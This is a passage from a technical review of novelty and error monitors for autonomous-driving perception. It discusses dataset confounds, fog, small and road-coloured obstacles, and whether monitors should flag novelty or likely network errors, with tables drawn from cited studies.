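Schmidt and colleagues then added the same fog to Lost and Found, so the images contained both an unknown obstacle and a change in conditions. They tested how well each network's pixel-level detector found the obstacles. FPR95 here measures false alarms on normal pixels.

| Fog density | U3HS: AP | U3HS: FPR95 | Prior2Former: AP | Prior2Former: FPR95 | Whole-image monitor: AUROC for fog |
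|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 26.1% | 66.6% | 16.8% | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7% | 45.4% | 67.6% | 16.0% | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 43.8% | 68.2% | 15.3% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 50.1% | 40.8% | 69.6% | 17.6% | 0.88 |

Prior2Former's performance hardly changed, and its AP rose slightly. For U3HS, the thinnest fog did most of the damage, raising false alarms from 26% to 45%. The whole-image monitor barely detected this fog. Thin fog may therefore be harmless for segmentation but still impair an unknown-object detector in the same car, so a low novelty score doesn't guarantee that every component still works.

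### What else differs in the hazard images

A high AUROC on Lost and Found means that a monitor can separate those images from Cityscapes, but it doesn't show which part of the image made the difference. Keser and colleagues regard the comparison as fair because both datasets come from German cities under similar conditions. Chan and colleagues confirm that the recording setup is the same, so the camera is unlikely to explain the separation.

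The locations in the two datasets are less well matched. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that Lost and Found comes from the Stuttgart area and typically shows housing areas, car parks and industrial areas. It also mentions irregular road surfaces and changes in light. Cityscapes shows ordinary urban traffic, so a car park with no obstacle in it might still get a high novelty score.

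The size of the obstacles makes this more plausible. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that they fill 0.11% of a Lost and Found image on average, which is equivalent to a square of about 48 by 48 pixels in a frame of two million pixels. If a monitor averages features over the frame, an object that small moves the average by roughly a thousandth of the difference between its features and the road's. Schmidt and colleagues' monitor couldn't reliably detect white boxes that filled less than 0.7% of the image, which is about six times the area of the average obstacle. Grounding DINO may do better, because transformers can give a small object more weight than its share of the image area.

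Bravo-Synobj allows a rough check because it adds synthetic objects to Cityscapes scenes. With the four simpler density models, Grounding DINO's larger encoder had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91 on Lost and Found but 0.58 to 0.76 on Bravo-Synobj. GradNorm's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.45. These monitors do worse when objects are added to familiar streets, so Lost and Found's unfamiliar streets probably account for part of their success there.

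The best monitors don't fit this pattern. Grounding DINO with a flow reached 0.99 on the synthetic objects, and the largest convolutional version of CLIP had about 0.94 on both sets with most density models. But inpainting can leave traces in the pixels, and a sensitive monitor might detect those instead of the object. The objects in the two datasets also differ in size and kind. The scenery explanation is inferred from the pattern of scores, and none of these experiments tested it directly.

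This doubt is stronger for the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle images, where most encoders in the main comparison missed almost nothing. Keser and colleagues attribute this to the combination of new objects and new surroundings. Without frames of the same roads without obstacles, nobody can tell whether the objects contributed anything.

### A near-perfect score that its authors reject

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues found this problem in their own results in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They trained FCDD, a detector that produces heat maps of anomalies, to separate clean roads from damaged ones. All the clean road images came from Cityscapes, and all the damaged ones from RDD2022, a collection of road damage images from several countries. The detector's AUROC was about 1.0 on 7,643 test images.

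The paper calls this result a "domain-shift artifact". It argues that FCDD learned to separate cameras, places and recording conditions instead of learning what damage looks like, and cites false alarms on lane markings as evidence.

FCDD had an unusually good opportunity to learn this shortcut because it trained on both groups of images. The monitors of Keser and colleagues and of Schmidt and colleagues trained only on normal images, but that doesn't remove the problem. A density model will still flag a frame if a new camera or street moves the frame's features away from the training data.

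Runwal and colleagues used FCDD mainly as a contrast to their proposed "semantic observer", a vision-language model that checks the scene once or twice a second and labels it "normal" or "anomaly". On 2,162 images from the same two sources, the observer flagged 47% of the damaged roads but also 38% of the clean ones. Its precision was 83%, but random flagging would have achieved 79%, because 79% of the images showed damage. The model had no training for this task, so the result is little evidence of how hard the damage is to see. It does show that two sets of images can be trivial to separate by source even when a model that looks for the hazard itself barely beats guessing.

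The observer did somewhat better on video clips from practice material for the British driving-theory test, catching 77% of the hazards but also flagging 47% of the normal clips. With the model's weights compressed to four bits to save memory and time, it caught only 11% of the hazards.

### The control that would settle it

A fair test would compare frames of the same stretch of road with and without the object. Researchers could film the stretch from a car, place a box on the road, and film again a few minutes later. The camera, street and weather would stay the same, so a consistent rise in the novelty score would have to come from the box. On half the roads, they should film with the box first, so that gradual changes in light don't favour one condition.

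The test should include both familiar and unfamiliar places. Suppose that a monitor gave these average novelty scores:

| | No box | Box on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar street | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar car park | 3.0 | 3.1 |

In a benchmark that compares empty familiar streets with boxes in car parks, the scores would differ by 2.1, but the box would account for only 0.1 of that difference. The AUROC would still be nearly 1 if scores varied little within each group.

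The researchers would need to count results by road rather than by frame. Chan and colleagues point out that Lost and Found contains many nearly identical frames because its makers sampled video densely. A single odd car park can therefore contribute many apparent successes. By chance alone, the run with the box would score higher on at least 15 of 20 roads only about 2% of the time.

Existing data could support weaker versions of the test. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) describes Lost and Found as sequences in which a car approaches objects on streets and car parks. If a monitor responds to the object, its score should rise as the object grows in the frame. The background also changes during the approach, so the test would still need a run along the same path without the object. For Bravo-Synobj, researchers could use the same image generator to redraw a patch of empty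 road as large as the object. If the monitor flagged these images as well, it would be reacting to traces left by the generator.

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) partly controls for scenery by taking both normal and hazardous scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, so the two groups share an image style, though not always a location. Its basic method splits each frame into 256 patches and uses DINOv2 features to find patches unlike any in a store of normal scenes. The method detected 57% of unknown objects, such as robots, but raised false alarms on 48% of the normal frames in that test. Across all types of anomaly, it detected 36% and had a false-alarm rate of 49%.

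Many of the false alarms came from vegetation and unusual buildings, and Ronecker and colleagues conclude that the method responds mainly to visual novelty. Removing small isolated detections lowered the overall false-alarm rate to 36% without reducing the number of anomalies found. The store of normal scenes was small, and DINOv2 was among the weaker encoders in tests by Keser and colleagues, so a monitor with more stored scenes and a stronger encoder might do much better in the same simulator.

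If a box on the road didn't affect a whole-image monitor's score, the monitor could still warn of unfamiliar places and dense fog. But the car would need an unknown-object detector to find the box, and engineers couldn't count the whole-image monitor as a backup for that detector.

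## Which hazards are missed because they look ordinary?

A near-distribution hazard is a dangerous object or situation that looks so much like the training data that its novelty score stays low. Some of these hazards contain nothing new. For example, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of the car should get a low score from any novelty monitor, because training sets are full of pedestrians. Missed unknown objects are a more awkward problem, because the monitor is meant to find them. Detectors tend to miss unknown objects that share features with a known class, such as road, and those that cover few pixels.

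### How a kangaroo can pass for a pedestrian

A network trained to separate known classes may discard information that doesn't help with that task. Suppose it reduces each object to two features, width and uprightness. In the training set, road is centred at (0, 0), cars at (4, 0) and people at (0, 4), all with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The detector measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class and raises an alarm if it exceeds 2.45, so about 95% of known objects pass without an alarm.

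| Object | Features | Distance to "person" | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | (0.5, 3.5) | 0.71 | no |
| Person under a large umbrella | (2.5, 4.5) | 2.55 | yes |

The kangaroo is closer to the centre of "person" than 78% of real people are, so the detector passes it and flags the umbrella instead. A third feature, for the tail, would let the detector catch the kangaroo. If that feature were 0 for people and 6 for the kangaroo, with the same standard deviation as the other two, the kangaroo's distance from the centre of "person" would be 6.04. But roads, cars and people all lack tails, so a tail feature would not have made the network more accurate in training.

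In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

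Many useless features can also hide a useful one. Suppose the network has 100 features, and the kangaroo is typical in 99 of them but three standard deviations from the mean in the one that detects tails. The squared distance of a normal object averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. The tail adds only 9 to that distance, which is well within the normal variation. Li and colleagues measured this effect in four ImageNet classifiers. Keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a given set of unknown images raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, they needed the unknown images to choose the directions, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

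Scores based on logits have the same weakness, because the network computes the logits from these features. Suppose a grey plank gets the logits (8, 2, 1) for road, car and person. Its softmax confidence is 0.997 and its energy is −8.0, so a monitor with the earlier energy threshold of −7 would not flag it. This mistake is worse than taking a kangaroo for a pedestrian, because the car will probably still brake for the kangaroo but has no reason to brake for what it takes to be road. A whole-image monitor is unlikely to catch the plank either, since a small object barely changes an average over the frame.

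### New classes in familiar-looking pictures

Most tests can't show how well detectors cope with new objects that look ordinary, because the new classes come from another dataset and differ in style as well. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) tries to remove this difference by taking its new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the standard thousand ImageNet classes. The pictures therefore share a source and a collection method.

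They then discarded every class that contains a known class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which contains the known class "ice cream". They also discarded classes that people can't reliably tell from known ones, such as violas, which look like violins. After about 26 hours of manual selection and review, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The normal group is ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns and sketches of known classes in the last. A good detector of new classes should therefore give the sketches lower novelty scores than the ImageNet-OOD images.

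| Score | Open Image-O (another source) | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |

On Open Image-O, ASH-B beat softmax confidence by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, no newer method beat softmax confidence by more than 0.9 points, and several did worse. Much of the apparent progress on new classes therefore seems to come from sensitivity to where the pictures came from. The last column supports this, because every method rated sketches of known things as more novel than photographs of unknown ones, and softmax confidence made this mistake least often.

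Sketches are an extreme change of style, so Yang and colleagues also compared semantic and covariate shift at equal strength. They used a separate network, not trained on ImageNet, to measure how far each picture was from its nearest ImageNet photograph. Energy, ViM and ReAct, another newer method, were better at detecting artistic renditions of known classes than photographs of new classes at the same distance. Even a small change, such as zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich, can have a large effect. The classifier's confidence fell only from 100% to 98%, but the share of ImageNet-OOD pictures that ViM rated as less normal than the ostrich fell from over 99% to 62%.

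Wang and colleagues, who also separate the two shifts, are more optimistic about some of the newer scores. In their tests with small photographs, the largest logit averaged an AUROC of 94.4% on foreign datasets, compared with 93.4% for softmax confidence. For held-out classes from the same kind of source, the figures fell to 90.3% and 88.9%. They attribute the advantage to the length of the feature vector, which tends to be greater for known images. This explanation suggests a limit. In the example above, the kangaroo's feature vector has a length of 3.5 and the average person's has a length of 4.0, so a score based on length would hardly separate them.

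Wang and colleagues also tested Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of foreign pictures. It was nearly perfect on small foreign datasets but did poorly at the scale of ImageNet. They found that the foreign training pictures overlapped with those in the small tests, and that a collection broad enough for the larger tests was hard to find.

Both studies concern image classification, so their numbers don't apply directly to driving, where a segmentation network processes an object together with its surroundings and many detectors are trained on pasted objects. ImageNet-OOD also doesn't test detection of deer or kangaroos, because Yang and colleagues removed all living things to avoid inconsistencies in the class hierarchy. The results are still a methodological warning for driving, since a detector that does well on unknown objects photographed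 in unfamiliar places may do much worse on a new object in a familiar street.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than poor benchmarks. A monitor should estimate how likely it is that an input comes from outside the training distribution. Feature distance measures how unusual the network's features are, and softmax confidence measures how strongly the network favors one known class. Neither is the same as novelty. Softmax confidence can be low for a familiar pixel on the edge between a car and the road, and high for the kangaroo even though it is new.

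A monitor that relies on a classifier's uncertainty can mistake familiar images for novel ones. The classifier is unsure about ImageNet photographs that have several correct labels, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse, even though they are from its own dataset. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The monitor can also miss images that are unknown. When thresholds were set to pass 95% of known images, scores based on logits missed more than 60% of the unknown images on average across 14 networks and several unknown datasets.

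Density models, which many whole-image monitors use, also measure something other than whether an input is unknown. In one of the paper's examples, known and unknown inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs scores −2 and 2 as equally novel, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left scores larger values as more novel and gets 0.92. Fitting the training data better can therefore make detection worse, although nobody could pick the better detector without knowing where the unknown inputs lie.

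An obvious remedy is to train a network on examples of an "unknown" class, but the network can still miss unknown objects that resemble a known class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is a serious concern for road detectors trained on pasted objects. Li and colleagues mention driving as a case where the unknown objects are different each time.

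Larger networks improve detection, but slowly. The researchers trained a linear classifier on features of both known and unknown images to estimate the best any detector could do with those features. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear detector might separate features that a linear one can't. The gap between this classifier and the best practical detector is better evidence for their argument.

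Later work supports part of the critique but attributes some failures to the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Memos, the supposedly unknown class, were still in the training data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Removing them and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. Driving benchmarks could contain the same error if they treated caravans or trailers as unknown, which are two of the classes that Cityscapes excludes from evaluation.

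Balachandran thinks this finding complements the critique rather than rebutting it. In 19 settings without the error, a classifier that had seen the unknown examples still separated them much better than any detector that hadn't. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) also found both bad tests and real difficulty. Removing known objects from 11 popular sets of unknown images lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. But on the paper's own test, which takes its unknown images from ImageNet's validation set, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 64.4%, meaning it misclassified most of one group.

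The critique is a convincing argument against guarantees, but it doesn't show that a detector will miss any particular road hazard. Whether it does depends on the objects and on what the network has learned.

### Unknown objects that resemble known classes

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested object detectors on unknown objects grouped by how close they were in meaning to the known classes. Near objects included foxes when "dog" was a known class, and zebras when "horse" was. Detectors identified about 14% of the near objects as unknown. For the most distant group, this fell to about 3% with scores based on the network's outputs and about 9% with scores based on its features.

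Object detectors were more likely to miss novel objects that were unlike the known classes, whereas in image classification, novel classes similar to the known ones are usually harder. A detector first has to draw a box, and it is more likely to draw one around something that resembles a known object. Similar objects got more boxes but were more often mislabelled as a known class, while most dissimilar objects got no box at all. AUROC did not reflect this difference because it covers only the boxes that a detector draws. In the older benchmark that Montoya and colleagues examined, a detector trained on driving images drew no box in up to 59% of the test images.

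For a car, a box with the wrong label is often better than no box. If the detector labels a zebra "horse", the planner still registers an object there. However, the near and far groups contain everyday photographs, and only the most distant group was tested with detectors trained on driving scenes. Those detectors were also less accurate on their known classes, so distance in meaning may not explain the whole drop.

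The road images from Chan and colleagues are a small test closer to driving. Their best detector, maximised entropy, had a pixel-level average precision (AP) of 92% on images with unknown animals and 79% on images with unknown vehicles, such as jet skis, rickshaws and carriages. Its object-level scores were 42% for animals and 16% for vehicles. Several other detectors also had lower object-level scores for vehicles, but some had a higher pixel-level AP for vehicles than for animals.

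Resemblance to cars is a plausible explanation, but maximised entropy training also used foreign objects, which probably included more animals than jet skis. That would fit the experiment with cups and hamsters. The comparison uses only 59 animal images and 23 vehicle images.

### Small and distant obstacles

The evidence on size is stronger. Lost cargo and other debris played a part in more than 50,000 US crashes a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). Much of this debris is small.

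Chan and colleagues tested detectors on three sets of road obstacles, and the table gives the share they missed. An obstacle counts as missed if its overlap with the flagged area is no more than a quarter, so a detector may still have flagged some of its pixels.

| | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found, without known classes | Small Obstacle dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of obstacles | 388 | 1,709 | 1,203 |
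| Average share of the image | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Missed by softmax confidence | 66% | 73% | 99% |
| Missed by maximised entropy | 35% | 37% | 96% |
| Missed by SynBoost | 34% | 45% | 84% |
| Missed by road inpainting | 20% | 37% | not tested |

The Small Obstacle dataset has the smallest obstacles and by far the most misses, but its images are also dark and blurry, because its makers designed it for cameras combined with lidar. A comparison within RoadObstacle21 is fairer. Chan and colleagues divided its obstacles, which range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, into eight groups by size. The smaller the obstacles, the more often detectors failed to flag even one of their pixels.

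These detectors date from 2021 or earlier. Newer ones find many more obstacles, but even a detector that catches most unknown pixels can do much worse on small objects. *Panoramic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2025) used a threshold that caught 95% of all unknown pixels in real panoramic images. At that threshold, the detector found 95% of the average large object but only 74% of the average small one. The typical small object covered 0.014% of the image.

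Many benchmarks leave out the smallest obstacles. Rai and colleagues removed obstacles under 225 pixels from their two German datasets and under 100 pixels from the Indian one, although they note that very small obstacles are common in all three. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 30 cm wide and high covers 225 pixels at 40 metres and only 56 at 80 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 55 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. To stop in time, the car must detect the box while it is still smaller than the 225-pixel cutoff used for the German datasets.

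Chan and colleagues also discard any flagged region smaller than 50 pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that this hides how well segmentation methods find small hazards. However, the filter made little difference to misses. Under a stricter requirement of half overlap, maximised entropy missed 177 obstacles on RoadObstacle21 with or without the filter, but removing the filter increased its false regions from 158 to 758. Detecting tiny obstacles therefore means accepting many more false alarms, unless the detector improves.

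Size in pixels is only a rough guide to distance, because a bolt nearby can look as small as a tyre far away. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded road objects up to 150 metres away with lidar and cameras, but they scored lidar detectors only up to 50 metres, the limit of the labels in their main training set. They also found that the networks often labelled unknown objects as known classes with high confidence. This confusion therefore isn't limited to cameras, even though lidar measures shape directly.

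### Obstacles that look like the road

A grey plank on grey asphalt may be the most dangerous near-distribution hazard, and it is also the one with the least evidence. Chan and colleagues report results by road surface, but not by how closely each obstacle matches the surface. Maximised entropy had an AP of 99% on gravel, 95% on grey asphalt, 77% on cracked road, 64% on a motorway and 43% on wet road with reflected sunlight. Cracks and reflections can also lower AP by causing false alarms. The obstacles and their distances differ between surfaces too, so the low motorway figure doesn't show that its obstacles looked like asphalt.

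Road inpainting erases patches of road, redraws them from their surroundings and compares the result with the original. This tests whether a patch looks like the road around it, rather than whether it belongs to an unknown class. On the motorway images, inpainting's AP was 83%, 19 points higher than maximised entropy's, but on cracked road it was only 21%. Across all of RoadObstacle21, it missed the fewest obstacles but produced 580 false regions, compared with 151 for maximised entropy. It could still miss a plank that closely matched the asphalt, because the redrawn patch would look much like the original.

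Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by placing boxes of the same size on the same road at 20, 40 and 80 metres, some painted bright orange and others the colour of the asphalt. Comparing the colours at each distance would show how much resemblance to the road matters, and comparing the distances for each colour would show the effect of apparent size.

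## Should a monitor flag novelty or likely error?

A novelty monitor gives no warning when the perception network misses a pedestrian on an ordinary street, because nothing in the frame is new. The same monitor may raise an alarm over a car in heavy snow that the network has labelled correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues conclude that a monitor should instead reject the inputs that the network gets wrong, whether or not they are new. They think researchers adopted novelty as a stand-in for error because they believed that a network works on the kinds of input in its training set and on little else.

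### Model scope

For a network $f$, let $\Omega(x)$ be the correct output for an input $x$. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Every other input is out-of-model-scope, and an ideal monitor rejects exactly those inputs. An ideal novelty monitor instead rejects everything outside $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$, the set of inputs that come from the training distribution. The two monitors disagree in two of the four possible cases:

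| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | No alarm needed | The novelty monitor misses the error |
| **Novel input** | The novelty monitor raises a needless alarm | The alarm is justified |

This criterion always justifies an alarm about an object outside the class list, because the network can't label it correctly. Needless alarms on novel inputs therefore always involve known classes, as with the car in snow. A monitor can miss errors on any street. If the network labels a clearly visible lorry "building" on a dry Cityscapes road, the frame is out-of-model-scope even if it looks familiar.

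A tester can decide whether an input is in the model scope using only the correct label and the network's output. The edge of the training distribution is much harder to locate. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, by factors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 1 appears to mean no change. The classifier's accuracy was 0.937, 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379, respectively. If "out of distribution" begins at factor 2, a perfect novelty monitor rejects every picture at that brightness, although the classifier gets 80% of them right. If it begins at factor 4, the monitor accepts every picture at factor 3, and the classifier gets 45% of those wrong.

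One option is to call a set of images out of distribution when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. The pictures at factor 2 are just within distribution if the level is 80%, but out of distribution if it is 90%. This definition is clear, but it applies to a whole set and depends on the network. A monitor can't use it to decide whether to flag a single frame, because even at factor 4 the classifier gets 38% of the pictures right.

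### A perfect novelty detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues then asked how safe a network would be with a perfect novelty detector, which they could simulate because they knew which test images were novel. They used three collections of small images as normal data and paired each with nine novel sets: three with new classes, three with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to make a network fail. Testing two networks on each of the 27 pairings gave 54 tests.

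When the novelty was a new class, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median test. All the errors it missed were on normal images. It missed a larger share when the novelty was a change in appearance or an attack, and the network had correctly labeled many of the images it rejected in those tests.

The 93% depends heavily on how common novel images are. Suppose a network gets 7% of 10,000 normal images wrong, and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, all of which count as errors. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. If the test adds only 100 such images, which is closer to ordinary driving, the detector catches 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%. On most roads, a monitor that finds only novelty would miss a much larger share of errors than in these tests.

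The choice of target also changed the ranking of six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, caught the most errors but not the most novelty. Guérin and colleagues improved a simple version by leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified. One of their networks got only 127 of 50,000 training images wrong, but such images are often outliers, and including them makes the boxes much larger. Without them, the monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and its precision stayed at 68%.

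These tests all concern classification, but *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that segmentation networks also handled some scans from unfamiliar sources well and failed on some from the familiar source.

### The assumptions behind accepting or rejecting all shifted images

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) reached the same criterion by addressing the dispute over whether a monitor should accept or reject shifted images of known classes. They point out that accepting all such images is right only if the network labels every one correctly, and rejecting them all is right only if it labels none correctly. Their monitor should accept an image if the network in use labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, so the right decision for the same image of a snowy street can differ between networks.

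Their experiments show that, without this rule, a better classifier can appear to have a worse monitor. A standard ImageNet classifier correctly labelled 36% of artistic renditions of known classes, and one with CLIP pre-training correctly labelled 61%. With a softmax-confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, the monitor accepted 72% of the renditions with the standard classifier and 92% with the CLIP one. The monitor does worse with the CLIP classifier if every accepted rendition counts as a mistake, but many of the extra acceptances have correct labels. At least 31% of the renditions were still accepted with wrong labels, since the monitor accepted 92% and the CLIP classifier labelled only 61% correctly.

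Averly and Chao also report that errors on shifted images are easier to detect when the classifier is more robust. Part of this trend arises because their measure, an F1 score for finding correctly classified images, rises with the share of such images. A monitor that accepted every rendition, and so detected no errors, would score 0.53 with the standard classifier and 0.75 with the CLIP one.

Softmax confidence was generally the best of five scores at detecting errors on both familiar and shifted images, but no score was consistently best at detecting new classes. This fits the critique by Li and colleagues, because uncertainty about the label is a reasonable sign of error but a poor sign of novelty.

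### Three Cityscapes networks in other places

The most direct driving evidence comes from Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. They tested three segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on KITTI-360, A2D2 and BDD100K. The networks were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab v3+, one built on a ResNet and one on the smaller MobileNet.

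Their monitor applies the Mahalanobis distance to the network's output instead of its internal features. For each pixel, it finds the most probable class and measures how far the 19 class probabilities are from their usual values when the network predicts that class correctly. The mean and covariance of those values come from up to a million training pixels per class that the network classified correctly.

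Suppose pixels correctly classified as "car" have an average car probability of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and pixels correctly classified as "fence" have an average fence probability of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If we compare only the probability of the chosen class, a car pixel at 0.70 is four standard deviations below its class average and a fence pixel at 0.70 is less than one above its own, although plain softmax confidence would treat the two pixels alike.

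A stricter threshold rejects more pixels, and Henriksson and colleagues plot the effect as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that the monitor keeps, and risk is one minus the IoU on those pixels. In the earlier example with six road pixels and four car pixels, the network classified one car pixel as road, so mIoU was 0.80 and risk was 0.20. If the monitor rejects the misclassified pixel, coverage drops to 90% and risk drops to zero. If it rejects a correct road pixel instead, coverage also drops to 90%, but risk rises to 0.21. So if risk falls steeply as the threshold tightens, the monitor is rejecting mostly errors.

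The researchers chose illustrative requirements of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. If some threshold meets both, they call the dataset in distribution for that network. This is the accuracy-based definition from the brightness example, except that the network may first discard pixels with uncertain predictions.

In the table, "pixels kept" is the coverage at 15% risk. AUC, given here for PSPNet, is the chance that the score ranks a wrongly labelled pixel as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one.

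| Test images | PSPNet IoU | AUC | Pixels kept, PSPNet | Pixels kept, DeepLab (MobileNet) | Pixels kept, DeepLab (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.48% | 0.89 | 99.19% | 98.18% | 98.67% |
| KITTI-360 training part | 74.41% | 0.77 | 94.59% | 62.22% | 98.31% |
| KITTI-360 validation part | 72.81% | 0.76 | 86.19% | 46.36% | 93.48% |
| A2D2 | 59.38% | 0.64 | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.66% |
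| BDD100K, USA | 46.86% | 0.63 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.07% | 0.61 | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

The monitor works well on KITTI-360, from Karlsruhe, where rejecting the most suspicious 14% of pixels lowers PSPNet's risk on the validation part from 27% to 15%. On the American images, PSPNet gets far more pixels wrong and the AUC drops from 0.89 to 0.63, so the monitor is least able to pick out errors where the network makes the most. It has to reject almost the whole image to lower the risk to 15%. On several datasets, a stricter threshold raised PSPNet's risk because the monitor was rejecting more correct pixels than wrong ones.

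The verdicts also depend on the network. The two parts of KITTI-360 come from the same city and cameras, but the MobileNet version passes on one and fails on the other. The ResNet version passes on both and nearly passes on A2D2, where it would have needed a risk limit of 15.24%. A carmaker that chose its network by Cityscapes results would have picked PSPNet, which had the highest IoU there but did worse than the ResNet version on every other dataset.

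### How far to trust the driving result

Some of these errors may be disagreements between annotators. A2D2, which a whole-image monitor also flagged as novel, splits some broad classes into finer ones, such as drivable cobblestone and normal street. A network trained on Cityscapes to label cobblestones "road" may then be marked wrong. KITTI-360's labelling rules build on those of Cityscapes, which may partly explain why the networks do better there. BDD100K uses the same 19 classes as the Cityscapes benchmark, so a mismatch in classes can't explain the networks' poor results on it. But some of its cameras don't face straight ahead, so the experiment can't separate the effect of American streets from that of camera angle.

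The choice of thresholds probably also makes the results in the table better than a car would achieve. For each image, Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds spread between that image's smallest and largest distance, then averaged the results over the dataset. They say that a car couldn't do this online. It would have to choose one threshold in advance.

Coverage treats all pixels alike, so a network could keep half of an image and lose every pedestrian. The 15% and 50% requirements would have to apply to particular classes to indicate much about safety. Still, the test is more practical than a novelty score because it measures how badly the network performs in a new place and how much the monitor can compensate, so engineers know whether to improve the network or, failing that, restrict the ODD.

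### Finding errors without labels

Engineers can use model scope as the criterion for testing a monitor, even though a car on the road has no labels and so can't check directly whether a frame is in scope. On the road, the monitor still computes a score from the image or the network, as novelty monitors do. But a score trained on normal data alone may not track errors very well, and several research groups have looked for better signals.

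Williams, De Martini and colleagues (*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, 2024) use unlabelled images to train a segmentation network to detect its own errors. They tested it in three driving domains, from dense city streets to off-road tracks. In the hardest, it beat other uncertainty and novelty methods by up to 10.7% in area under the ROC curve. Bogdoll, Sartoris and colleagues (*Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation*, 2024) train two models for the same task, one with human labels and one without, and look for failures where the two differ, which can't reveal an error that both models make.

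Other monitors are trained to predict a network's errors from its internal features, using examples of past errors. According to *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), researchers have mostly applied such techniques to classification and much less to object detection. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) built such a monitor for camera-based object detectors. They ran a trained detector on labelled images outside its training set and marked each frame in which it missed a vehicle or person. They then trained a small transformer to identify these frames from averaged features at four depths of the detector's network.

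On KITTI, a set of urban driving images, a monitor that used the detectors' internal features predicted missed objects with an AUROC of 0.91 for one detector and 0.84 for another. A monitor that used only their confidence scores got 0.85 and 0.74. On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light, the results were 0.80 and 0.72 with internal features, and 0.80 and 0.70 with confidence scores alone. Internal features therefore helped much less on the more varied images, where a monitor would be more useful.

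Such a monitor is also specific to one version of the detector. After an update, the existing error labels record the old detector's mistakes, so engineers have to run the new detector on labelled images and retrain the monitor. A whole-image monitor with its own vision model needs retraining only when the reference images change.

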